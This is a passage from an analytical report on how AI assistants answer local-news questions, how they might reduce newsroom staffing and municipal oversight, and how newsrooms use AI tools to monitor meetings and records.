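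Some of the Hindi gap came from the mix of topics, and running the searches from American servers may have widened it. A small American weekly could have a similar problem if search engines rank a regional television station above it, but nobody appears to have tested this.

AI assistants do even worse when a question contains a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues changed one fact in each of 100 questions about North American news, for instance by asking about the survivors of an avalanche when the article had described the victims. Four models that had scored 88% to 96% on normal questions scored 19% to 70% on these. GPT-5 did worst and accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

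The researchers designed these questions to mislead, so assistants should fail less often in everyday use. But a resident without a local paper may rely on rumor and ask "Why did the board fire the superintendent?" when it did not. A newspaper story would correct that mistake without anyone having to ask.

### Places with little reporting

Software improvements can fix many errors about national news, because correct reports exist somewhere. Waldman (2025), in *How to Solve AI's Community News Problem*, argues that local news is different because the facts may never have been published. OpenAI similarly concedes that ChatGPT's usefulness for local news depends on journalists who are "still out there covering it."

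Waldman expects assistants in such places to rely more on social media, press releases and aggregation sites. That seems likely, but Waldman bases it partly on ChatGPT's answer to a question about the subject, and a chatbot's description of its own weaknesses is poor evidence of how it behaves.

*LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tests what models know about 526 US counties, using 14,782 questions drawn from census data, local Reddit discussions and local news. The 4,662 news questions came from articles published in 2020 and 2021. The best system, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, answered 56.8% of the non-numerical questions correctly. No system answered more than 15.5% of the numerical questions correctly.

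Web search did not always help. GPT-4.1's score on the non-numerical questions fell from 47.0% to 35.6% when it could search. *LocalBench* reports a gain of 13.6 points for Gemini, but that figure matches a comparison between Gemini 2.5 Pro with search and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash without it. Search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's own score by only 4.3 points. These models are more than a year old, and a question about a minor event in 2020 is probably harder than one about last night's vote, so the scores are a poor guide to how well a current assistant would answer.

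*Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?* (Gao and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) used a similar set of more than 12,000 questions to compare how well models did on different places. Models did better on urban areas than rural ones when the questions came from local news. They did better on rural areas when the questions came from social media, apparently because they handled the slang and back-and-forth of big-city discussions poorly.

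This is the closest available substitute for comparing communities with and without a newspaper, but it is a rough one. Most news deserts are mainly rural, but many rural counties have a good weekly, and Bell was in the middle of a huge urban area. No published audit appears to make the comparison directly.

Suzgun and colleagues, *LocalBench* and the McGill audit all took their questions at least partly from published news. A town with no reporter has no articles to take questions from, so these tests leave out the places where assistants may do worst. To include those places, researchers would have to write questions from other sources, such as recordings of public meetings.

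Even when an assistant finds a local article, AI may have written some or all of it. Russell and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, used software to detect AI-written text. It flagged 9.3% of articles as wholly or partly AI-written at papers with circulations below 100,000, compared with 1.7% at larger ones. Such an article can still rest on a reporter's notes, but if it doesn't, the assistant is summarizing another AI system's summary and can repeat its mistakes.

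### What people in news deserts read online

Before AI assistants became common, many people feared that misinformation would fill the gap left by local papers. *An evaluation of online information acquisition in US news deserts* (Greene, Pisharody and colleagues, 2024) tested this with data from millions of users of Microsoft's Edge browser, collected in August and September 2021. It defined a news desert as a county without a local newspaper. This is looser than Medill's definition, because such a county might still have a radio station or a news website.

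People in news deserts did not visit more low-quality news sites than people elsewhere. The median county without a paper had 721 visits to such sites per million page requests, compared with 1,302 in counties with one paper and 1,461 in counties with more. After adjusting for factors such as income, education and politics, the researchers found no significant difference. Search engines and social media were no more likely to send people in news deserts to these sites.

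Greene and colleagues found some evidence that people in news deserts read more national news. They ran the comparison in three ways and found an increase each time, but only one of the increases was statistically significant. If the increase is real, people who lost their local paper mostly turned to national news. An assistant that draws heavily on national outlets would give them even more of it.

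The study can't show what losing a newspaper does, because it compares different counties at one time. Desktop browsing data also overrepresent older people. The data come from 2021, so they describe what people chose to click on, which may differ from what an assistant chooses for them.

### Local elections and fake local sites

Evidence on local elections is thin. Waldman writes that assistants often gave wrong information about elections, including how to register and where to vote, but doesn't separate local races from national ones. Waldman also cites a study of elections in Switzerland and Germany in which a third of answers contained errors such as wrong dates or outdated candidates, again without separating the two. ChatGPT once falsely stated that an Australian mayor had been convicted of bribery.

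In November 2024, Poynter (2024) asked ChatGPT's search tool who to vote for. The tool returned recommendations on Florida's ballot amendments from Reason, a national libertarian magazine. Florida newspapers would normally cover these statewide questions. The tool was new at the time, and a single test is weak evidence of how it works now.

The most recent figures are for elections in general. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). School board races get far less coverage than national contests, so errors about them may be more common, but the study doesn't measure that.

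Some websites that look like local newspapers are fakes, and chatbots have cited them. Waldman recounts that in July 2024 the ratings company NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated Russian propaganda 32% of the time when tested on false stories from one influence operation. The chatbots cited a network of fake local news sites run by John Mark Dougan, whom NewsGuard describes as a Kremlin propagandist. NewsGuard chose stories it already knew the operation was spreading, so the 32% does not measure how often propaganda appears in ordinary answers. The test also did not measure how often chatbots repeat false reports about a town's own affairs.

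In the browser data, "pink slime" sites received almost no traffic in 2021, in news deserts or anywhere else. But if an AI assistant retrieves an article from one of these fake sites, the story can now reach people who would never have found the site, and it appears under the assistant's name instead of the site's.

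## How much oversight could AI intermediaries remove?

The main studies of newspaper closures can't measure AI's effect on local oversight because their data end between 2015 and 2018, so any figure for AI rests partly on guesses. Under fairly pessimistic guesses, fewer web visits would lead local newspapers to cut about 5% of their reporters, which is less than the share of jobs the industry lost in one recent year. The damage would be uneven, though, because a small newsroom that cuts one job may lose its only council reporter.

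### Which kinds of oversight need readers

If an AI assistant leaves a council story out of its answers, bond investors, prosecutors and regulators can still act on it. So borrowing costs, corruption and company violations should change little as long as newspapers keep reporting. The omission matters more for what voters know, whether they vote, and how much federal money their county receives.

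A worst case for chatbots gives some idea of the scale. In Pew's survey, 9% of American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes. Suppose all of them stopped seeing any coverage of their representative in the House. Snyder and Strömberg found that the share of people who could name a House candidate was 28 percentage points higher with full congruence than with none, so the fall across all adults would be

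0.09 × 28 = 2.5 percentage points

By the same method, turnout would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The true effects should be much smaller, because few of these people rely on chatbots alone and the chatbots' answers often include newspaper reporting.

AI could even increase exposure to watchdog reporting. Very few people in Bell read the Los Angeles Times, but a resident with an assistant could have asked about the city manager's pay once the story was out. Reduced exposure is mainly a risk in places that still have a working newspaper, because a county where nobody reports on the council has little local coverage for residents to miss.

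Production loss is also harder to reverse. A prosecutor can find an unread article years later, but nobody can go back and cover a meeting that reporters missed. For most outcomes that researchers have linked to newspaper closures, the larger danger from AI is that lost visits will lead to fewer reporters.

### The $1.1 billion estimate

Rebuild Local News estimates that local governments in news deserts pay an extra $1.1 billion a year in interest. The estimate does not factor in AI, but its method already puts a dollar figure on the absence of reporters. Any similar figure for AI would have the same weaknesses. Dermot Murphy, one of the estimate's two authors, also co-wrote the bond study.

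Colorado shows how the calculation works. Governments there sold $13.89 billion of municipal bonds in 2025. About 31.5% of Coloradans live in counties that the group counts as news deserts, so it assumes that those counties did 31.5% of the borrowing. An average bond lasts about 11 years, which means that governments are still paying interest on the bonds of the previous ten years too. The group multiplies by 11 to include them, then adds 8.6 basis points of interest:

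$13.89 billion × 0.315 × 11 × 0.00086 = $41.4 million a year

That is about $55 for each household in the affected counties. Adding up every state gives $1.1 billion, or $38 per household.

The 8.6 basis points are a weighted average. Revenue bonds make up about 60% of borrowing, and the group gives them a penalty of 11 basis points. It gives general obligation bonds, the other 40%, a penalty of 5. But 5 is roughly what Gao and colleagues found for all bonds together. Their estimate for general obligation bonds was only 2.1 basis points, too small to distinguish from chance. With their separate estimates, the average is

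0.4 × 2.1 + 0.6 × 10.6 = 7.2 basis points

and the national total falls to about $920 million.

Multiplying by 11 may also count some debt twice. When a government sells a new bond to pay off an old one, it stops paying interest on the old one, but the calculation includes both bonds. The group acknowledges that it treats 2025 as a typical year, although government borrowing varies from year to year.

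A more serious problem is that most of these counties don't appear to have lost a daily newspaper during the years the bond study covers. The United States has 3,144 counties, and Gao and colleagues tracked dailies in 1,266 of them between 1996 and 2015. The remaining counties, nearly 1,900, had no daily in the data. Rebuild Local News counts about 2,000 counties as news deserts, so more than nine in ten of them probably had no daily to lose in those years. The bond study measured what happens after a paper closes, so it can't show whether a county that has gone without one for decades pays a similar penalty.

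### Counting the people in news deserts

The estimate assumes that 21.2% of Americans live in news deserts, meaning counties with no newspaper in the yearbooks that Gao and colleagues used. Those yearbooks list dailies, so a county with a good weekly still counts as a desert. The classification is also about a decade old.

The Local News Initiative at Medill counts only 238 counties, because any professional, locally based source of news keeps a county off its list. The estimates differ even more in population than in counties. Rebuild Local News puts New York State's extra cost at $152 million, or $76 per household, which implies that about 2 million households and 5 million people in the state live in news deserts. Medill's 2024 list for the whole country covered only a little over 3.5 million people in 208 counties, according to The Daily Northwestern, the university's student newspaper.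 A year earlier, Public News Service (2023) reported three million people in the 200-odd counties then on the list.

At the 2024 average of about 17,000 people per county, the 238 counties would have 4 million people, or 1.2% of the population. The table rescales the $1.1 billion to each definition and changes nothing else in the calculation. The second row uses a figure from Metzger (2025), in *The State of Local News 2025*, for counties with one local news source or none.

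| Who counts as living in a news desert | Share of Americans | Extra interest per year |
|---|---|---|
| County without a daily (Rebuild Local News) | 21.2% | $1.1 billion |
| County with no source or only one (Medill, 2025) | about 14% | about $740 million |
| County with no source (Medill, 2026), if it were 2% of the population | 2% | about $104 million |
| County with no source (Medill, 2026), from the 2024 average | about 1.2% | about $60 million |

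The lower figure is the better guess for Medill's definition. The 2% figure would be right only if the 30 counties added since 2024 had a total of more than 3 million people, which is unlikely because most news deserts are rural.

But $60 million isn't simply the corrected version of $1.1 billion, because the bond study measured the loss of a daily, after which a weekly may remain. Excluding every county that has a weekly therefore makes little sense. The true cost also depends on whether counties that never had a daily pay the penalty. Assuming they do, the $1.1 billion is best read as the cost of not having a daily newspaper, and it is a poor measure of the cost of having no local news at all.

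### The claimed return on a subsidy

Rebuild Local News argues that public money for reporters would pay for itself. Hiring 15,000 reporters at $60,000 each would cost $900 million a year. If that eliminated all $1.1 billion in extra interest, taxpayers would gain $200 million, a return of 22.2%.

The subsidy would increase the number of local journalists in the country by more than half and give each of the 2,000 counties seven or eight new reporters. The country has roughly 26,500 local journalists, based on the Rebuild Local News count of 7.8 per 100,000 residents, which is adjusted for part-time and non-local work.

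The program's return depends heavily on the size of the interest penalty. If the penalty is 7.2 basis points instead of 8.6, the return drops from 22.2% to about 2%. At 5.5, the bond study's average for all bonds, the program would save about $700 million, less than it costs. Even at 8.6, the reporters would have to remove more than four-fifths of the penalty for the program to break even. The evidence that they could is weak, since Gao and colleagues found that yields barely moved in the 42 counties where a daily newspaper opened.

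Timing is a bigger obstacle. Governments generally keep paying the interest rate they agreed to when they sold a bond, so new reporters can lower only the cost of future borrowing. Even if the penalty disappeared on the program's first day, the saving would be about $100 million in the first year and would take 11 years to reach $1.1 billion a year. Over those 11 years, the program would cost $9.9 billion and save $6.6 billion. It would not recover its cost until its 28th year, although it could do so sooner if governments refinanced early.

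Some of the extra interest also goes back to people who live nearby, so it is not entirely a loss to the public. Gao and colleagues note that local investors do much of the trading in municipal bonds.

Lower borrowing costs alone probably wouldn't pay for the program, at least not for decades. But the calculation leaves out any reduction in corruption, pollution or waste. Those benefits could easily be worth more than the interest savings, so the reporters could still be a good investment.

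### What Craigslist did to newsrooms

Craigslist is the nearest precedent for a technology that takes newspapers' income without doing any reporting. Classified ads supplied about 30% of newspaper revenue around 2000, according to *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization* (Butts, 2025). Craigslist ran most classified ads for free.

Craigslist opened in different places at different times. *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2025) uses this to compare newspapers before and after the site reached their county. The data come from yearbooks covering more than 1,500 dailies from 1995 to 2010. About 45% of the papers never had a local Craigslist site and served as a comparison group. Craigslist tended to reach large places with good internet access first, so the study adjusts for both. After that adjustment,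 the site's arrival date was unrelated to how many staff or readers the local paper had.

In the 2021 draft by Djourelova and colleagues, the average effect was a loss of 1.2 jobs per newspaper, about 6% of those listed in the yearbooks. Papers with a manager just for classified ads, a sign that the paper relied on those ads, lost about 14% of their jobs. The cuts grew over time and fell especially on editors who handled politics, while sports and entertainment were largely unaffected.

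Political coverage shrank too. In the draft, mentions of local members of Congress fell by around 30% in affected papers, with no matching fall for national party leaders. Butts, who describes the later version, reports that mentions of candidates in local congressional races fell by 12% on average. The two figures may cover different politicians or papers, so 12% is the safer one to use. Gregory Martin, one of the researchers, told Butts that he hadn't expected the cuts to be so concentrated in political reporting.

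Readers who were interested in news then stopped reading the newspapers, and there was no sign that they made up for it with online news or other media. Turnout didn't change significantly, but fewer people split their votes between parties, and ideologically extreme candidates did better. Competition for one source of advertising income had reduced the news that papers produced, and this affected elections within a few years.

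It is much less clear whether Craigslist caused newspapers to close. The draft found no significant change in the number of papers per county. Gao and colleagues found that the chance of a closure rose by 9.6 percentage points, while Heese and colleagues found a rise of less than half a percentage point. Some of the disagreement may arise because Gao and colleagues counted papers that cut back to fewer than four days a week as closures, and studied counties near Craigslist's cities instead of the cities themselves. Still, falling revenue seems more certain to shrink newsrooms than to close them.

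Craigslist's effects also spread beyond classified ads. Seamans and Zhu (2014), in *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets*, found that the papers most dependent on classifieds raised subscription prices, lost circulation and had to charge less for display ads. Losing web visits could similarly hurt both advertising and subscriptions, because a paper with fewer visitors has less to offer advertisers and a smaller staff to attract subscribers.

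Craigslist is an imperfect comparison for AI intermediaries. It took income from newspapers but carried no news, whereas AI intermediaries offer a substitute for a paper's stories and so compete more directly for its readers. But web visits probably pay for a smaller part of a local paper than classifieds once did, and newspapers had far more staff to lose in 2000 than they have now.

### From lost visits to lost reporters

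A simple chain can connect AI to reporting jobs:

fall in visits × share of revenue that depends on visits × share of the loss passed on to reporting jobs

Suppose AI reduces visits to a newspaper's website by 30%. Suppose also that 20% of the paper's revenue depends on those visits, and that each 1% fall in revenue leads to a 0.8% cut in reporters. The result is

0.30 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 4.8% fewer reporters

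All three inputs are guesses, and the first is pessimistic for current AI. Agarwal and Sen's experiment implies that AI Overviews reduce clicks from search by about 16% overall. If a third of a newspaper's visits come from search, it would lose roughly 5% of all visits and, by the same calculation, only 0.8% of its reporters. More extreme guesses give a much larger loss. If AI eventually removed half of all visits, 40% of revenue depended on visits, and the newsroom was cut in proportion to the lost revenue, the newspaper would lose a fifth of its reporters.

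The 20% figure is hard to check because a newspaper's accounts don't usually show how many subscribers first arrived through a search. A weekly that earns nearly all its money from print could be well below 20%, and a digital startup without newsletters or grants could be far above it.

The effect of Craigslist on newspapers provides a loose check on the 80% figure. Papers that relied on classified ads cut about 14% of their jobs. If classifieds brought in 30% of their revenue and they lost half of that, revenue fell by 15%, and the percentage cut in jobs was about 93% as large as the percentage fall in revenue. If they lost all of it, the cut was about 47% as large. These papers probably earned more than 30% of their revenue from classifieds, which would lower both figures. The yearbooks also list named staff by job title, so they may miss some ordinary reporters. Both 80% and 50% are plausible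 values.

Of 26,500 local journalists, 4.8% would be nearly 1,300 people and 0.8% would be about 200. These are high estimates, since the count may include broadcasters and others who don't depend on newspaper websites.

Newspapers are already shrinking at a similar rate. Industry jobs fell by 7% in the year before Metzger's report. Analysts expect newspaper revenue to drop by about 5% in 2026, mostly because of weak print advertising and slowing digital growth, according to the Local News Initiative. In the chain, AI costs a paper 6% of its revenue in total, slightly more than one ordinary year of decline. AI may already be causing some of the current decline, so adding the two losses together could count some of it twice.

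Even so, a loss of that size could matter to a paper with no profit left. The Local News Initiative says independent owners work on very slim margins while newsprint and fuel costs rise. The chain also leaves out any payments from AI companies to publishers and any time that AI tools save reporters.

### Why a staff cut is not a small closure

Reporters almost certainly don't all contribute the same amount of oversight, so multiplying the 4.8% by the effect of a closure is unreliable. If losing a newspaper adds 10.3 basis points to borrowing costs, this method suggests that losing 4.8% of its reporters might add 0.5, or about $32,000 over the life of a $65 million bond issue.

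Small newsrooms can't cut 4.8% of their reporters. The Southern Illinoisan has three news reporters, so a 4.8% cut would be about a seventh of a job. In a group of similar papers, roughly one in seven would lose a reporter, or a third of its news staff, and the others would lose nobody.

The loss of oversight also depends on which reporters a paper loses. The Craigslist evidence suggests that political coverage suffers most, in which case a 5% cut in staff would reduce oversight by more than 5%. But Peterson (2021), in *Paper Cuts*, found that the share of articles about politics stayed fairly stable after staff cuts, which suggests that papers cut other subjects too. A typical staff reduction still led to 300 to 500 fewer political stories a year. At Peterson's rate of 500 fewer stories for every 12 reporters lost, losing one reporter means about 40 fewer a year.

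Officials may not react equally to each of those stories. Losing one of five reporters who sometimes attend council meetings may hardly lower officials' risk of getting caught, but losing the last one lowers it a great deal. The bond study fits this pattern, since yields rose after a closure in counties with three or fewer dailies but not in counties with four or more.

When a paper closes, reporters lose their jobs, but readers also lose the habit of picking it up, sources no longer know whom to call, and there may be nobody left to pay a lawyer when a city refuses to release records. A smaller paper can preserve some of these habits, contacts and legal funds, which is a reason to expect that cutting half the staff, for example, would do less than half the harm of closing the paper. But the closure studies mostly measured the loss of papers that were already shrinking, so they may understate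 the value of a healthy newsroom.

The staffing studies by Usher and Kim-Leffingwell and by Rubado and Jennings don't resolve the matter, so there is no reliable way yet to estimate the effect of a 5% staff cut in basis points, corruption cases or votes.

### Pricing a higher risk of closure

The bond evidence is easier to use if AI makes a closure more likely. Take a county whose last newspaper closes and which then sells a $65 million bond issue. At 10.3 basis points over ten years, it pays an extra

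$65 million × 0.00103 × 10 = $669,500

If AI raises the chance of that closure by ten percentage points, the expected cost is a tenth of this, or an average of about $67,000 per county. For every ten such counties, one more would lose its newspaper and pay the full amount, and the other nine would pay nothing extra.

The ten points come from the highest of the three Craigslist estimates. If the rise is half a point, the upper limit of what Heese and colleagues found, the expected cost is about $3,300. In their draft, Djourelova and colleagues found no significant change, which is compatible with no cost. AI may also be a smaller shock than Craigslist, since it would take 6% of revenue in the chain above, while Craigslist affected a source that had once supplied 30%.

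The dollar amounts are probably too high for the places most at risk. The $65 million is the average bond issue in a study of counties that had a daily newspaper. A typical county on Medill's 2024 list had about 17,000 residents, so an issue that size would mean nearly $4,000 of debt per resident. The 10.3 basis points, however, may understate the effect of losing a county's last paper, because the counties studied had up to three dailies before the closure and some still had one or two afterwards.

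Medill lists 249 counties that have only one news source and, according to Metzger's model, a better than 40% chance of losing it within ten years. If AI added ten percentage points to the risk in each of them, which is a guess, about 25 more counties would end up with no local source. That is nearly as many as the record increase in such counties in 2026.

### Measured inputs and guesses

The table lists the numbers behind the AI calculations and the data that could improve them.

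| Input | Value | Basis | Data that would improve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in yields after a closure | 10.3 basis points | Measured for dailies, 1996–2015 | Yields after recent closures, including weeklies |
| Fall in visits caused by AI | 30% | Guess; about 5% if adapted from the experiment on AI Overviews | Visits to local news sites with and without AI summaries |
| Share of revenue that depends on visits | 20% | Guess | Publishers' accounts, with new subscribers traced to their first visit |
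| Share of the loss passed on to reporting jobs | 80% | Guess; Craigslist suggests roughly 50% to 90% | Revenue and payroll records from the same newspapers |
| Oversight lost per reporter | No value | Unknown | Meeting coverage, records requests and bond yields after staff cuts |
| Increase in the chance of closure | 10 percentage points | Borrowed from the highest Craigslist estimate | Closures among papers that relied heavily on search and those that didn't |

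Researchers could adapt the Craigslist design to estimate several of these numbers. Google introduced AI Overviews to all American users at about the same time, so there is no city-by-city rollout to study. But newspapers differed in how much they depended on search before May 2024, as they once had in their dependence on classified ads. If the papers that relied most on search have since cut more reporters than similar papers that relied on it less, AI summaries are a likely cause. The test would need to separate the effect of AI summaries from that of other changes to Google's search results, and would require traffic records that publishers and Google mostly keep private.

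## Can AI do a local reporter's watchdog work?

AI tools can now do much of a local reporter's listening, searching and reading, and newsrooms have published stories that began with an automated alert. People still do the questioning and most of the checking, and the tools can search only what officials have recorded or released. Nobody appears to have tested whether officials behave better when software monitors them but no newsroom is involved.

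When a newspaper cuts staff, less oversight is lost if these tools let the remaining reporters follow more meetings.

### Listening to meetings

The San Francisco Chronicle has 150 journalists, about half of them on local news, for a region with nine counties and more than 100 municipalities. Its owner, Hearst, built a tool called Assembly to follow the public meetings that reporters can't attend. O'Rourke explains in *Hearst’s new tool harnesses AI to expand local news coverage* that more than 200 programs check government websites every hour for new recordings. Assembly transcribes each recording and emails reporters when a keyword comes up. Reporters can also ask a chatbot about the transcript, and timestamps link the text to the recording so that they can check it before publishing.

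Assembly transcribed 13,119 hours of meetings between May 2024 and April 2025. Listening to them all would take one person more than six years at 2,000 hours a year. Reporters asked for just over 1,500 summaries in that time. If the average meeting lasted three hours or less, those summaries covered at most about a third of the meetings. Reporters may have read other transcripts directly, but for many meetings a keyword alert was probably the only way anyone would notice something. The keywords have to be chosen in advance, which is hard to do for a problem that nobody suspects yet.

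Connecticut Public, a public broadcaster, uses a system that looks for possible stories in town meetings without depending on keywords. When a town uploads a meeting to YouTube, the system transcribes it, picks out up to three items that might be news and posts short summaries for the staff. According to Local Media Association's *How Connecticut Public Used AI to Uncover More Local Stories* (2026), one summary pointed to unusual spending that came up in a seemingly routine finance board discussion. Another described residents' complaints to Hartford's city council about a prominent nonprofit. Both led to further reporting, and two of the broadcaster's highest-engagement stories of the year began as tips from the system.

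According to Current's *Building audience trust*, an editor at MPR News in Minnesota learned from a tool called LocalLens what a school district was paying for GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. No reporter had attended the meeting that the LocalLens report covered. A colleague searched more of the tool's reports, found the same problem in a district across the state and wrote about the trend.

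In cases like these, AI reverses some production loss, since the stories might never have been written without it. But the accounts come mostly from the organizations involved and their trade press, which have little reason to publicize failures. None of the accounts gives the number of tips that led nowhere. Each tool's alerts also went to a working newsroom that could follow them up.

Coverage depends on where governments post their recordings. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, collected more than 25,000 council meetings from 115 California cities and found that using YouTube alone would have left out a significant share. The smallest city in their collection had about 31,000 residents, so we can learn little about small towns even from this data.

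### Errors in transcripts

*Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) compared seven transcription systems on difficult recordings of conversations. Average error rates, which count wrong, missing and added words, ranged from 34% to 55%. Council meetings should be easier to transcribe because people mostly take turns at a microphone, but *PUBLICSPEAK* (2025) found that speakers in council recordings sometimes forget to switch the microphone on or a noisy audience drowns them out. The software also invented text, especially in clips about a second long. Using 30-second segments reduced this problem. Speech recognition is known to be less accurate for some racial groups, so a monitoring tool could miss more of what residents from those groups say.

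AI can also attribute words to the wrong person. Martin and Venugopal had research assistants identify 1,300 speakers from transcripts and compared their answers with an AI model's. Both gave a name in 960 cases. The last names matched exactly in 74% of those cases. In 125 of them, or 13%, the names were completely different, and the model had usually named someone else at the same meeting. The research assistants could also have been wrong. A study of thousands of meetings can tolerate some of these mistakes, but a newspaper that attributes an accusation to the wrong resident could face a libel claim.

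AI makes mistakes even when separating officials from the public. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, Liu, Wang and Shi (2026) used a Google model to classify speakers directly from the audio, and it got 87.7% of them right. That is about two mistakes in a meeting with 16 speakers, the median number. The people who labeled the recordings disagreed about as often, which suggests that some speakers are hard to classify.

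Newsrooms deal with these errors by going back to the recording. When the Connecticut Mirror needed quotes from a 12-hour meeting, it used a searchable transcript to find them and checked them against original documents, according to News Machines, a newsletter about AI in journalism.

### Errors in summaries

*I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (CJR, August 2025) tested four chatbots on summarizing local government meetings in Georgia, Ohio and New York. In summaries of about 200 words, three of the four did better than human writers, with more facts and almost no invented ones. In summaries of about 500 words, the chatbots included only about half of the facts in the human versions. A person needed three to four hours to write a longer summary, while a chatbot took about a minute.

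Newer models leave out less. Zhong, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline*, tested GPT-5.4 on 34 council meetings and found its summaries covered 85% of the points and decisions in a reference list. With about 30 items per meeting, a summary would miss four or five.

About 75% of the claims in GPT-5.4's summaries matched the reference. Some of the others may have been true, because AI models wrote the council references and a true detail missing from the reference counted as an error. Scores also depended heavily on the grading method. An earlier model, GPT-5.1, scored 69% for accuracy on council meetings when the researchers checked claims one by one, and 97% when another AI model judged each summary as a whole. These scores are therefore a poor guide to how often a council summary misleads its reader.

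Omissions are a particular problem for watchdog work because wrongdoing can look routine, as the Connecticut finance board discussion did. This is a risk even though the missing items may usually be the dull ones.

### Votes and money

CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers California's state government, runs Digital Democracy, a database that combines legislators' votes, campaign donations and hearing transcripts. Its AI "tip sheets" flag unusual votes and possible conflicts of interest. *How CalMatters Uses AI to Keep Officials Accountable in State Politics* (National Press Foundation, 2026) describes a demonstration in which reporter Ryan Sabalow looked up a wildfire liability bill that had died in committee. The database showed that the committee's members had received millions of dollars from oil industry unions that opposed the bill.

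The best-known investigation to use the database examined how California legislators can kill a bill by not voting, which avoids a "no" that opponents could quote later. Reporters analyzed more than a million votes and showed how bills to punish fentanyl dealers had died without a single recorded "no", according to *Digital Democracy* by CBS News, CalMatters' partner on the story. Finding this pattern by hand would have taken far longer.

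The effect on legislators seems modest so far. CalMatters wrote in The Almanac that a year after the original investigation, legislators were still dodging difficult votes, although several promised to do better. CalMatters editors constantly review the database for accuracy.

A donation followed by a helpful vote doesn't prove that the donation bought the vote. Sabalow told the trainees, "You're never going to be able to beat being in the room ever." He uses the database to find questions and still relies on sources to explain what happened.

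Copying Digital Democracy for city councils would be difficult. A state has one legislature, but local donation and voting records are scattered across thousands of governments in different formats. Council votes are also a weaker clue, because most of those in Martin and Venugopal's data were unanimous. Spending records might be more useful, but the Connecticut tip came from officials talking about spending, not from an automated check of the town's accounts.

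### Requesting and reading records

Robert Sanchez writes two Axios newsletters, which OpenAI helped launch, for a pair of Colorado counties that together are larger than Rhode Island. While working on a story about AI in policing, he used ChatGPT to draft a public records request and find the right person to send it to. Software built by Axios then checked the draft for problems that might get it rejected. When the documents arrived, he used ChatGPT to compare them with his request and found that three files were missing. ChatGPT drafted a second letter, and he had the files by the end of the day, according to CJR's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026).

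Checking for missing files is tedious, and a reporter covering two counties alone might easily skip it. But this was a single success, with an agency that cooperated. If an agency refuses, a newspaper may need a lawyer and enough money to go to court.

AI could also overwhelm the offices that answer records requests. It can write a request in seconds, but someone at city hall still has to find the records, read them and black out private details. Suppose a clerk can answer ten requests a week and AI raises the number that arrive from ten to 15. After a year, 260 requests are waiting, and a new one takes six months to reach the front of the queue. That delay would also affect reporters and residents who wrote their requests by hand. Using AI to search and redact would help clerks, but an error might release a crime victim's address. It is unclear how much AI has increased the number of requests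 so far.

AI has already proved useful for reading large collections of documents. In January 2026 the Justice Department released roughly three million pages about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The New York Times built an AI agent that turned reporters' questions into database searches and cited the documents behind each answer. It also matched duplicate documents, which made new material easier to spot. Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues (2026), in *Epstein Files Engine*, report that more than 100 journalists used the agent and that it contributed to at least 20 stories. They argue that such agents work best for exploring source material, with people doing the writing.

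Few local papers could build anything similar, though many have much smaller sets of documents. *FieldGuide* (2026) tested an agent on 38 documents that Chicago police had released in response to 18 records requests. Three people rated 15 story ideas it produced, but one had built the tool and only one was a journalist. The test is too small for a local editor to conclude much from it.

### Limits in local newsrooms

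Many local reporters do not yet use AI this way. For *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can*, Cifliku and Heuer (2026) interviewed 21 journalists at local and regional papers in western Germany in summer 2025. The journalists used AI mainly for headlines, summaries and brainstorming, and rarely to analyze data. When asked how they would investigate local crime figures from hundreds of police press releases, several said they would avoid the story or pass it to someone else.

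Some of the obstacles are matters of skill, which training or better software could fix. Others would remain:

- Five of the journalists warned that checking AI output can double the work it was meant to save.
- Official data often arrived late or incomplete, and police figures contained mistakes.
- Journalists' topics changed so often that few tasks were worth automating.
- Much of their information came from people they knew, including some who gave them sensitive material.

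The interviews can't show how common these problems are, and the journalists watched videos of two research prototypes but didn't try them. The tools have also improved since 2025. But better software can't correct a police report that was already wrong, and one participant pointed out that "AI cannot go into a room full of corrupted politicians."

Local papers also use AI to write. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, a detection study by Russell and colleagues, found far more AI text at small papers than at large ones. Only seven of 200 flagged articles disclosed the use of AI, and 186 of the 200 papers had no public policy on it. The study also reports that 41% of the articles labeled AI-generated contained invented claims, 8.2 times the rate for human-written articles. The share of AI text was highest in weather stories, at about 28%, and only about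 5% in stories about crime and the law, so the watchdog beats may be less affected. These findings rely on detection software, which can't determine how a particular article was written.

In Cleveland, reporters send their notes to an AI "rewrite desk" that drafts the story. The story carries only the reporter's byline unless the reporter did very little, such as forwarding a press release. In CJR, editor Chris Quinn compared AI to Excel and said the newsroom had never disclosed its use of Excel. But unlike a spreadsheet, AI can make up quotes, and readers who knew that AI had drafted a story might check it more carefully. Quinn's approach does have a benefit, since reporters who write less can spend more time reporting.

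### An assistant with no newsroom behind it

A resident of a town without a newspaper can already upload the town's budget to an AI assistant and ask why the water bill went up. The assistant costs little or nothing, is available at any hour, and will explain the same table repeatedly.

Martin and Venugopal found that people who spoke at public meetings were older, whiter, more often male and more likely to own homes than registered voters in general. An assistant could help people who can't spend an evening at city hall, but easier access doesn't necessarily bring in different people. When cities ended remote participation after the pandemic, fewer members of the public spoke, but the mix of speakers did not clearly change, except perhaps in age. People who use chatbots for news already tend to follow it closely, so assistants may mostly help residents who were paying attention anyway.

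An assistant that waits for a question doesn't help someone who suspects nothing. It also answers in private. If 500 residents separately learn from an assistant that their city manager earns $787,637, each may be angry, but none of them knows about the other 499, and the council doesn't know about any of them. When a newspaper prints the same figure on its front page, readers know that other residents have seen it too, and officials can expect public pressure.

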